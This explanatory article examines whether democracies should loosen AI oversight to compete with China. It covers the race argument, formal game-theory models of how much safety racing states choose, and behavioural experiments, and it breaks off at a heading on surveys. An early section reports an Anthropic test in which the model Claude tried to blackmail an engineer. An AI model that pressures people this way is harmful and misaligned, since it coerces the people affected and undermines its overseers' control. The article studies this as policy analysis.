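# Democratic oversight of AI development in competition with less transparent rivals

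## What oversight is, and the argument that rivals make it too costly

Democratic oversight of artificial intelligence is the power of legislatures, courts, independent agencies and the public to learn, question and change what AI developers and security agencies do. It applies mostly to the companies that build frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) and to the armed forces and intelligence services that use them. The leading companies are American, and their nearest competitors are Chinese companies that work under a one-party government that holds no open hearings on its AI policy.

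Many politicians and executives in democracies, especially in the United States, argue that governments should loosen or delay oversight because rivals with fewer constraints would otherwise take the lead. This is the race argument. A lead here is the time between one country's best models and another country's equally capable ones.

### The parts of oversight

Some parts of oversight reveal information. Disclosure rules require companies to publish facts they might prefer to keep private, such as safety test results or accident records. Whistleblowers tell outsiders things that published documents leave out, and reporters uncover what companies and officials don't volunteer. In legislative inquiries, elected members can make executives and officials answer questions in public. Inspectors read records that are too secret or commercially sensitive to publish, and report whether the people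 they inspect are following the rules.

Other parts of oversight can stop a company from doing something. When a rule requires testing before release, an agency or an outside examiner checks an AI system for dangerous abilities, and the company must wait for the result before releasing it. Courts can order a company to hand over documents, compensate people it has harmed or stop an unlawful practice, but usually only after someone sues.

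The parts of oversight depend on one another. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a House hearing on competition with China titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a paper in which the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer in a test scenario. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, answered that safety testing might reduce such risks. Dunn said he was not sure he felt much better. Dunn could ask about the test because Anthropic had chosen to publish the result.

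An insider can supply knowledge that disclosure forms do not capture. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, traces the American debate of September 2026 to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that he had heard executives and senior researchers express fears that they phrase more mildly for the press.

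### Three claims about a rival

People who describe a rival as "without constraints" tend to conflate three claims: that the rival discloses less, that it has weaker rules, and that it accepts more risk. Any one of these can be true without the others.

China is a fair example of binding rules without transparency. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, notes that scholars have to infer Beijing's intentions from public messages and successive revisions of its rules. But the rules do constrain companies. Abiri (2025) recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that China has required security assessments of generative AI services since 2023, and that Baidu had to wait roughly six months to release its chatbot ERNIE-Bot while regulators completed one. The United States came closer to the reverse in 2025. Congress held open hearings and companies filed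 policy requests that anyone could read, while President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safeguards.

Risk acceptance is also a separate matter. Suppose two governments have the same laws, run the same tests on the same model and publish the same results, which put the chance of a serious accident at one in a hundred. One could approve the release and the other refuse it only because they tolerate different levels of risk.

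The distinction matters because people often use evidence for one claim to support another. A secret programme may be reckless or very careful, and its secrecy prevents outsiders from telling which. Whether strict rules show caution depends on what they require. The Chinese measures also demand adherence to "core socialist values", and a regulator could enforce that strictly while paying little attention to whether a model might escape its operators' control.

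### The race argument in premises

Officials rarely lay the argument out in full. Its strongest form, assembled from what they said in 2025 and 2026, runs like this:

1. The country that leads in AI gains an economic and military advantage too large to give away. Trump told reporters in Ireland on 13 September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He had made the same link in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order that opens by tying American leadership to "national and economic security and dominance across many domains".

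2. China is close behind and will not slow down if the United States does. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", warned in June 2026 that overregulation could cost the country a lead of six to nine months, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. In a post of January 2025 that Abiri quotes, Sacks complained that President Biden's order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". He added: "Obviously not."

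3. Oversight slows developers by enough to matter against so narrow a lead. Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", a line that GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) records; Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*, read the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing that year, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

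4. Restraint at home does not keep dangerous systems out of the world. It changes who builds them first. Cruz gave Politico the bluntest version in September 2026, as Nellis (2026), in *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All*, relates with some disgust: "I'd rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots."

5. The leader is best placed to deal with the risks afterwards. Trump said in Ireland that winning would itself help to address them.

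From these it follows that democracies should loosen or delay oversight, at least until their rivals accept comparable limits.

The argument can hold even if AI is dangerous. Premise 4 gets stronger the more dangerous the technology is, so listing dangers does little to persuade people who hold it. Trump added a different argument when he told the same reporters that critics were raising "things that won't happen". If that were true, oversight would have little to prevent, and China would hardly matter to the question.

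The premises also depend on different claims about the rival. Premise 2 requires that China would keep developing AI whatever America does, and premise 4 matters only if China would handle the same system less safely or use it for worse ends. The fact that China discloses less does not establish either claim.

Few of these officials oppose every rule. Trump's order sought to limit regulation by the American states, but it also called for a "carefully crafted national framework" that would let the country win, as TheWrap reported in *Trump Signs AI Executive Order to Preempt State-Level Protections* (2025). Vance acknowledged in September 2026 that "there are obviously risks to AI" and said the administration wanted to "regulate smartly" while staying ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). Cruz was meanwhile working on a bipartisan bill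 about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks, as Phillips notes in *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (2026). The dispute is therefore mostly about how much delay a rule can cause before the delay does more harm than the rule prevents.

People in different parties and countries make this argument. Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, though he also wanted safeguards. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that state rules could undermine national security. In China, the computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in *People's Daily* that AI was the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". Each country can cite the other's statements as a reason to hurry.

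### Three assumptions beneath it

Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". He describes it as a wager that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that near-term oversight could bring. He argues against the wager, but his account of its assumptions is useful even to readers who disagree with him. For the wager to be sound, he says, three things must all be true.

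The first is a durable lead. A temporary burst of speed has to become an advantage that rivals cannot quickly match or surpass. People who expect this to happen cite the billions of dollars that data centres cost, the export controls that keep advanced chips from China, and the difficulty of replacing a model once it is built into software that customers use every day.

The next assumption, which Abiri confusingly labels "low drag", is that licensing, disclosure rules and compulsory red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) impose costs or delays large enough to matter in the race, so that removing them would yield a real gain in speed. The proposed mechanisms are that compliance takes money from development, that a review lasting months is a long delay in a field where models change within months, and that founders and investors move to wherever the rules are lightest.

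Finally, the argument requires a net benefit to security, meaning that the advantages of reaching the frontier first must outweigh the new vulnerabilities that come with fast, lightly governed deployment. This draws on an older idea in international relations, which Abiri takes from the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, that a clearly stronger state seldom has to fight because weaker ones would be foolish to attack it. Some analysts add that an early lead in AI compounds, because the first state to reach the frontier gains better intelligence, cyber operations and military planning.

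Abiri allows one exception to the requirement that a lead last. If a single year of superiority produced something decisive, such as a breakthrough in defence, the trade might be rational even if the lead then disappeared.

### The argument from correcting errors

An opposing argument is that open societies are good at finding out when something has gone wrong. Its best-known recent statement comes from Condoleezza Rice, the former Secretary of State who directs the Hoover Institution at Stanford, in the Stanford Engineering podcast episode *The future of emerging technologies*. Rice expects mistakes with AI and "would rather have those mistakes take place in a democracy", because there Congress will hold hearings and reporters will investigate, whereas the Chinese government would hide its failures as, in her account, it did with COVID. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of another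 podcast interview, she similarly argued that democracies are safer stewards of frontier technology than authoritarian states.

One reply to the race argument is that oversight helps keep a democracy ahead. A country that learns early of a flaw in its models can repair it before the models run its hospitals or weapons, but if officials conceal the flaw, the country will keep building systems that depend on the flawed models.

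Rice herself draws the opposite conclusion. She puts herself in the "run hard and run fast category" and says the prospect of mistakes in the open is one reason she favours a light touch on regulation. But hearings and reporters can correct only what they discover, and frontier AI is largely the work of private companies that decide for themselves what to publish. Dunn's question about blackmail depended on such a decision. If a light touch means fewer duties to disclose, it weakens the advantage Rice is counting on. A defender of her view could answer that a state can regulate lightly what companies build and still require them to disclose a lot. That position seems coherent, but anyone who holds it accepts that transparency norms, the rules and habits that decide what a state or company discloses about its work, have to be maintained even in a democracy.

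Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University who studies AI regulation, told Phillips that independent evaluators inside companies could help the public understand what those companies are building. He said that "the less we know", the more can go wrong.

The weak point of error correction is timing. It works on mistakes that are visible and survivable, and only as fast as committees act, so even a society that is excellent at learning from accidents can learn too late from a large one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. He adds that four years ago AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

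### Competing at a governed pace

Some people who reject both the race argument and a halt accept the competition but want someone to govern its speed. Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and pause development until Congress has created an oversight agency. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. Embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners with continuing, employee-like access, would confirm that they had done so. The next step would be coordination among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments to the extent that anyone can verify compliance.

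Amodei accepts that a lead matters. In 2023 he told the Senate that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries, and he still thinks a slowdown made little sense then, because studying the weak models of the day would have taught researchers little about controlling stronger ones. He argues that an extra year or two of study would now greatly reduce the danger, and that a coordinated slowdown could provide that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He also wants Washington to deny China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, as Stan reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). The two requests fit together, since a longer lead leaves more time for safety work. But they also make the plan's last step harder, because it needs the cooperation of Beijing, which has called the plan a Cold War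 script.

Objections came from several sides within days. Sacks asked why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, presents this question as unanswerable, but Amodei's essay contains the partial answer that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support. The companies' appeals for regulation felt to Vance like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

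Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should police itself, particularly when the company proposing the pace is ahead and preparing to go public. An agreement among executives to slow down may be wise, but it becomes democratic oversight only if legislators, courts or the public can see its terms and change them.

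In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions the premise that Amodei shares with Trump. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks of a lead, "on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long?" He also asks how a small advantage in a model would become military domination, when factories, energy and alliances matter too.

Much of this disagreement can be tested against evidence. Comparisons of American and Chinese models over time can show how long leads last, and release records can show how many weeks a testing rule adds. Chinese laws and their enforcement bear on whether Beijing restrains its own developers, and against which dangers. Reports of AI incidents, compared with the history of nuclear and space programmes, can test whether open states find and fix their errors sooner. Formal models show when a careful state gains by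 matching a reckless rival and when doing so only adds to the danger, though they can't establish the facts. Premise 1 is the hardest to check, because nobody has yet seen a lead of a few months in AI decide a contest between great powers.

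## Formal models: how a reckless or secretive rival changes a state's choice of safety

The race argument rests on the claim that when a rival refuses to slow down, a careful state does better by taking more risk too. Researchers have modelled this claim using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They use the models to work out what a sensible government would do if China were cautious, reckless or merely hard to read, and the answers depend heavily on how far apart the two sides are in the race.

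### A race between two states

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a 2013 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that appeared in a journal in 2016. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Safety precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus the level of safety it chooses, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then runs its system, and the probability of avoiding disaster equals the safety level it chose.

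Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made this a contest between two states and added luck. Their model has five ingredients:

- x is a state's capability. It depends on things like national income and military spending, which a state can't change much during the race, and it can lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ with equal probability.
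- s is the safety a state chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). It is also the probability that the technology works without disaster if that state wins.
- k is performance, equal to x − s. Each unit of safety costs one unit of performance. This is the safety-performance tradeoff, the choice between making a technology safe and winning the race.
- m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning.
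- η (eta) is enmity, or how much a state loses when its rival wins safely. It is greater than 0 and at most 1.

State 1's chance of beating state 2 is

P₁ = exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]

where exp(z) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. A performance advantage of 0.1 wins 62% of the time when m is 5 and 88% of the time when m is 20.

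State 1's expected payoff is

U₁ = s₁·P₁ + (1 − η)·s₂·P₂

where P₂ is the rival's chance of winning. The first term covers a safe victory, which is worth 1. The second covers a safe victory by the rival, which is worth 1 − η. A disaster is worth 0 to both states whoever causes it, so it adds nothing to the sum. At η = 1, a state regards its rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster. The model leaves out anyone who would actually prefer the disaster.

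A state that raises s₁ makes its victory safer and also less likely. Everything that follows comes from how states balance those two effects.

### When luck plays no part

As m grows without limit, luck stops mattering and the state with the higher performance always wins, as in Armstrong and colleagues' original race. Suppose both states can see each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta).

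The laggard can overtake only by being less safe than the leader by more than Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win with safety just under s − Δ, which is also roughly its payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − η)·s. Overtaking pays only when s − Δ is larger than (1 − η)·s, which means when s is larger than Δ/η. So the leader chooses the most safety it can without tempting the laggard:

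leader's safety = min(1, Δ/η)

With an enmity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.45, the leader chooses a safety of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. The laggard chooses a safety of only 0.05, but it never wins and never runs its system, so all the danger comes from the leader hurrying to stay in front. Either doubling the gap to 0.9 or halving the enmity to 0.45 is enough to make the leader take every precaution, which reduces the risk to zero.

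The units of Δ matter for the argument about oversight. A gap of 1 equals everything a state could gain by dropping all its precautions. Measured in time, a leader that is six months ahead, and whose full precautions would take four months, has a gap of 1.5 and no reason to cut any of them. If the same precautions take a year, the gap is 0.5, and at an enmity of 0.9 the leader would choose a safety of about 0.56. Whether the lead of six to nine months that Sacks was afraid of losing is long or short therefore depends on how many months the precautions take.

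### What the states know about each other

Both papers also consider secrecy by comparing three situations: neither state knows any capability, even its own; each state knows only its own; or both states know both. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the second situation private information and the third public information.

Armstrong and colleagues give exact formulas for the race without luck. The table shows these formulas for two states, with percentages for an enmity of 0.9.

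| What the states know | Chance of disaster | μ = 1 | μ = 1.44 | μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − μ/(2η), or 0 if that is negative | 44% | 20% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + η)) if μ is below 1 + η, otherwise (1 + η)²/(3μ²) | 65% | 49% | 13% |
| Both capabilities | η/μ − η²/(3μ²), if μ is at least η | 63% | 49% | 27% |

Risk falls from left to right because a larger μ means states differ more in capability, so cutting corners is less likely to change who wins.

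States are safest when they don't know even their own strength, because each can't tell whether taking a risk would change who wins the race, and knows its rival can't tell either. But states are rarely that ignorant. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this case as a lower bound on what real states know, though Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to it, because nobody knew how hard the problem was.

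Under private information, each state knows only its own strength, x, and chooses a safety level of x/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1, where η is enmity. Weaker states therefore take more risk. With μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the strongest possible state would choose a safety of 0.76 without seeing its rival's strength. If it could see that the rival was only 0.45 behind, it would drop to 0.5. In this model, a rival's secrecy is not enough to make a strong state neglect safety. A state that believes itself weak may do so, and Emery-Xu and colleagues use the American missile build-up of the late 1950s as their example.

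Under public information, two states cut corners when they can see that they are nearly level, even if both are strong. Under private information, the winner has cut corners only if both states are weak. As μ grows, the chance that both are weak falls faster than the chance that they are nearly level. Openness about capabilities therefore doubles the risk in the last column of the table and slightly lowers it in the first.

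Emery-Xu and colleagues then reintroduced luck, which changed their conclusion about openness. In their graph, which uses μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, the public race is safer than the private one when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher. (At m = 6, a performance advantage of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.) Luck matters more as m falls, so cutting corners does less to help a state win. States that can see they are evenly matched respond to this quickly, because a small advantage had helped them so much. States that can't see each other's strength respond slowly, and the weak ones keep taking risks in the hope that their rival is weak too. As m approaches 0, nobody takes any risk in either race.

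One formula in the paper appears to contain a mistake. Under this formula, openness is more dangerous in a race without luck when μ > ((1 + η)³ + η²)/(3η), which puts the changeover at about 2.84 when enmity is 0.9. The formulas in the table put it at about 1.44, which matches the paper's graph. They also give a condition with (1 + η)² in place of (1 + η)³, which applies only when μ is at least 1 + η. The error doesn't affect the argument about luck.

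Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that m is hard to quantify, so it is unclear whether AI falls above or below 6. They suggest that states probably believe m is high when they expect fast progress and feel sure about what progress requires. Early in a field's development, m should be low and openness helpful. In 2023 they warned governments against hype about human-level AI because experts thought it was decades away. That warning looks weaker now that models have improved so quickly. A government applying their reasoning today would have more reason to think m is high, and so to worry about publishing exactly how capable its best models are.

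### A rival that minds disaster less

So far, both states have feared disaster equally. To represent a reckless rival, Emery-Xu and colleagues give each state its own value for a disaster, d, and give autocracies higher values. The higher a state's d, the less bad a disaster is for it compared with winning.

In all three information cases, the expected safety of the race rises or stays the same as the average cost of a disaster rises (their Proposition 8). Races that involve autocracies are therefore more dangerous, partly because a democracy facing an autocracy that cuts corners chooses less safety than it would against another democracy.

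In the race without luck, suppose a democracy leads by 0.3, both capabilities are public and enmity is 0.5. (These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the paper.) Against a laggard that values disaster at 0, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40%. If the laggard instead values disaster at 0.2, it is more tempted to overtake, and the leader's safe limit falls to Δ(1 − d)/η, or 0.48. The risk rises to 52%, although the democracy's values haven't changed.

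If the democracy keeps its safety at 0.6, the laggard overtakes it with a safety just under 0.3, and the risk jumps to about 70%. This result is the models' strongest support for the race argument, because the careful state's restraint lets the careless one get the technology first and puts everyone in more danger, including the democracy.

The same example gives only narrow support, because a reckless rival matters most when it is close behind. If the democracy led by 0.625 or more, it could take every precaution and the reckless laggard still wouldn't find it worthwhile to overtake. If the two states swapped places, the leader's safety would return to 0.6, because in this special case only the laggard's attitude to disaster limits how cautious the leader can be.

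The result also depends on the assumption that autocrats mind an AI disaster less than democratic leaders do. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research showing that democracies take more care than autocracies to reduce casualties in war, and write that "we might expect" the same in technology races, but they don't test this. One can argue the opposite, since a ruling party whose first aim is to stay in power has a great deal to lose from a system it can't control. If that party feared disaster more than elected politicians do, the democracy would be the reckless rival in the same model.

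The model also separates recklessness from secrecy. It represents a rival's attitude to disaster through d, and its secrecy through what each state knows about capability.

### When a laggard gambles

In the races above, each state chooses its level of safety once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead models when a state uses a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. In this model, a state can wait, and a close race is not always the most dangerous kind.

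If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back from the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners on safety to try to win. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. The laggard is dangerous when it can still win, but probably only by taking a risk. Once it has caught up, it has a decent chance of winning without a gamble, and if it is hopelessly behind, it gains little from trying.

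This complicates any plan to make a race safer by lengthening the lead. In the one-shot model, a wider gap always allows the leader more safety, but Stafford and colleagues' results suggest that the effect depends on how far behind the rival ends up. Denying chips to China, for example, might leave it too far behind to compete, or only slightly behind and more hostile, which could be worse than parity. The models cannot determine which outcome export controls would produce.

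The same paper finds that when competitors are avoiding the riskiest version of a technology, research that makes that version safer can tempt them to use it, and the extra use can cancel some or all of the benefit. Economists call this risk compensation. A safer design may therefore reduce the total danger less than its test results suggest, though this doesn't mean governments should neglect safety research.

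### When disaster costs more than defeat

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that a self-interested state must race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. In the paper's model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if that state wins, and pausing brings none. The model sets the value of winning safely at 1 and measures the harm from losing control of the AI, C, on the same scale.

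Four patterns can result:

- Both states race, because each fears a rival's victory more than a catastrophe.
- Each state prefers a joint pause but will race if it expects the other to.
- The leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.
- Both states pause, because catastrophe would cost too much.

The paper's formulas give thresholds for C when two evenly matched states have little uncertainty about the technology and compete for a prize that the winner keeps entirely. If C is below about 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If one state instead has a capability lead of 0.3 on the paper's scale, it does best by pausing even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard keeps racing unless it puts C at 3.9 or more.

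Roussel and colleagues allow catastrophe to cost more than the prize is worth, which they present as an advance on Armstrong and colleagues. The difference is smaller than it looks, because their payoffs convert to the older scale as η = W/(1 + C), where η is enmity, W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and C is the cost of catastrophe. With W at 1 and C at 9, enmity is 0.1. In the older race without luck, a leader with a gap of only 0.1 could then take every precaution.

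The conversion shows that the word "enmity" is ambiguous. A state can have a low η because it gets on well with its rival, or because it greatly fears what the technology might do. A government that sees China as a bitter enemy could still have good reason to be careful if it thinks losing control of AI would be far worse than coming second. Much of the dispute between supporters and critics of the race argument is about how these two outcomes compare.

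Two of the paper's authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. This affiliation matters little for the formulas, because anyone can check them. The paper's claim that governments increasingly fear losing control is weaker because it relies heavily on events of 2023 and 2024, including Biden's order on AI safeguards, which Trump has since revoked.

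Roussel and colleagues also give both states the same C, and leave unequal beliefs to later work. Several other recent models have the same limitation. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two identical countries that agree about every benefit and risk and choose between normal and accelerated development. They find that acceleration wins when being first is worth more than the perceived danger, and that cooperation becomes more stable when it isn't. The race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is also symmetric. Because such models treat both sides alike, they can explain how two equally cautious countries end up in a reckless race, but not what a country should do about a rival more reckless than itself.

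The most pessimistic results tend to come from models that assume pessimistic payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes that competing states drive safety work down to the lowest workable level. It assumes that they value being ahead of each other over being safe, and its result holds only if safety work slows progress. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a single encounter between America and China and finds that mutual sabotage is the stable outcome, although cooperation would give both the most growth. People who cite these results as proof that a race is unavoidable are often restating what the models assume.

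### What the models leave out

These models treat each state as a single player that picks its own safety level, and none includes a legislature. In reality, companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek choose most of their own precautions, and they compete with domestic rivals as well as foreign ones.

The number of competitors strongly affects the risk of disaster. When teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 20% chance of disaster for two teams and 68% for five, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9. Adding teams also raises the risk when all capabilities are public, but can lower it when each team knows only its own.

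*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the chance that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human mental work) causes disaster when it arrives. Beyond a certain market size, firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative for them. In the model, mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances. If much of the hurry comes from competition among domestic firms, a government that loosens its rules to beat China may mostly speed up that competition.

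Elections create further games inside each country. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American governing party has to think about the next presidential vote, which may lead it away from the country's long-term interest. Oversight can counter or reinforce that tendency, depending on what voters reward.

A more serious omission is the value of the information that oversight produces. In every version of the basic race, a state knows exactly how safe its technology is, because s is both its choice and the true probability of success, so this information is worth nothing to it. Real governments don't know s and have to learn about it through test results, whistleblowers and accident reports. A leading state that believes its safety is 0.8 when it is really 0.5 will take risks that it would refuse if it knew the true value.

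The effect of safety on speed is also an assumption. Because performance equals x − s, the first precaution slows a state as much as the last. Premise 3 of the race argument, that oversight slows a state enough to matter, is therefore built into the equation. If a few quick tests could remove most of the danger, a leader could be fairly safe without giving up much of its lead. But it might have to skip the last precautions, even with a comfortable lead, if they were extremely slow.

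The loser of the race may also cause a disaster. In the basic model, only the winner runs its technology, but AI companies in both countries release systems throughout the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues add a version in which the loser's safety also affects the risk. Each state then takes less care, because part of the benefit goes to its rival. With capabilities unknown, no luck, μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, giving the two states' safety equal weight raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 56%.

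"Public information" in these papers means that both states know both capabilities, not that companies publish their safety methods or report their accidents, so the finding about openness doesn't amount to a general argument against transparency. Publishing a safety method could make it easier for a rival to take more care, and an accident report could correct a false belief about s. The models include neither benefit. The two kinds of information overlap, since a report that a model broke into a computer system also shows a rival what the model can do. A government worried about a close race could ask companies to leave out the details that reveal capability and still require them to report the failure.

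Openness in the models is also mutual, but the race argument is about a democracy that publishes its work and a rival that hides its own. In that case, the lagging rival can see whether a gamble would be worthwhile, while the leading democracy has to guess. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure and spying to future work, so neither their private-information case nor their public-information case covers the situation that worries American officials most.

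States in these games also do not make promises that others can check. A law that legislators debate in public and courts enforce shows a rival how much safety a state has chosen. That visibility is valuable when each side would pause if it trusted the other, and a secretive government would struggle to match it. In a close and decisive race it could backfire, because a laggard that knew the leader was bound to a high level of safety would know how much of its own safety it had to give up to get ahead.

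Finally, the models assume that what each state knows is set before the race begins. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy, which makes robust public debate about the dangers harder. If so, a government that speeds up in response to a secretive rival will probably become more secretive itself, and its legislature will find it harder to learn how much safety the government has given up.

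## Experiments and opinion surveys

The formal models describe how a state would act if it understood the race it was in. They can't show whether people actually respond that way to a risk-taking rival, or whether the citizens of a democracy want their government to win if that means weaker rules. Researchers have used games to study the first question and surveys to study the second.

### A race for small stakes

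Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned the race into a game for pairs of players. They recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in studies, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant played a company racing one anonymous competitor to "technological supremacy", under these rules:

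- In every round, both players choose Safe, which moves them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moves them 1.5 steps.
- Unsafe also earns more at once. Against a Safe rival it earns 2.4 units, while Safe earns 1. Against an Unsafe rival it earns 2, while Safe earns 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average.
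- The player with more steps wins 100 units, worth £2. Players who tie split the prize.
- A winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk is the winner's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a cap, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Tied players face the same kind of risk.

Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units. Two who always chose Unsafe could each expect about 61 units under the 10% cap, 27 under the 60% cap and 7 under the 90% cap. Players therefore earn far more from mutual caution when the risk is high, but that caution is fragile because a player whose rival always chooses Safe can win the whole prize with a single Unsafe move. In a nine-round race under the 90% cap, that move carries only a 10% risk of a setback.

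Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected players to be more careful under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe moves, but it didn't.

The researchers added the 10% cap later, and that group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, more often than the 60% group. (One caption in the paper reverses this difference.) The comparison is weak because the 10% group played months later and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the earlier group. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for nationality and other personal characteristics.

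The paper's main findings come from patterns the researchers looked for afterwards. The clearest is that players tended to match their rivals. In the two fullest statistical models, a rival's Unsafe move predicted an Unsafe move by the player in the next round, with coefficients of 0.61 and 0.64. The smaller coefficient multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would raise an even chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. But the effect was weaker in the type of model that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, which gives each pair its own general level of risk-taking. The coefficient there was 0.28, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3, and it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

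The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter in one of the two full models (p = 0.048). In the other, which left out players' first-round choices, the effect was smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction, with slightly more risk-taking by those who were ahead.

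A game like this can show that people can react in a certain way, but not how strongly a cabinet would react. The players were mostly young adults competing alone for a few pounds, with no advisers, voters or legislature, and a setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk. They also saw each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk after every round, so the experiment doesn't show how people treat a rival that hides its actions.

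If governments match each other's behavior as these players did, American officials are right to expect one side's recklessness to spread to the other, but restraint that a rival can see should spread too. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend monitoring and credible commitments for that reason, although they didn't test either.

### Playing the part of Beijing

Role-playing games put people closer to the position of a government. In *Intelligence Rising*, participants act as the leaders of states and AI companies during an AI race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws lessons from several years of running the game. The players came mostly from the United States and Europe, and many were much more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. The organisers doubt that players' confidence made their portrayals accurate, since even Americans struggled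 to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

Players' expectations are a serious problem for anyone who wants to use games such as *Intelligence Rising* to predict what China would do. If players expect Beijing to be reckless, they will play it that way, and the race will reflect their expectations. The organisers also learned by watching games rather than by comparing groups that played under different rules, so they did not measure the effect of secrecy or oversight. They found that players arrived knowing more about AI risks as the years passed, which steered the games towards the harder problems of coordination. The game is probably more useful for training officials than for forecasting.

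### Whether Americans would accept slower development

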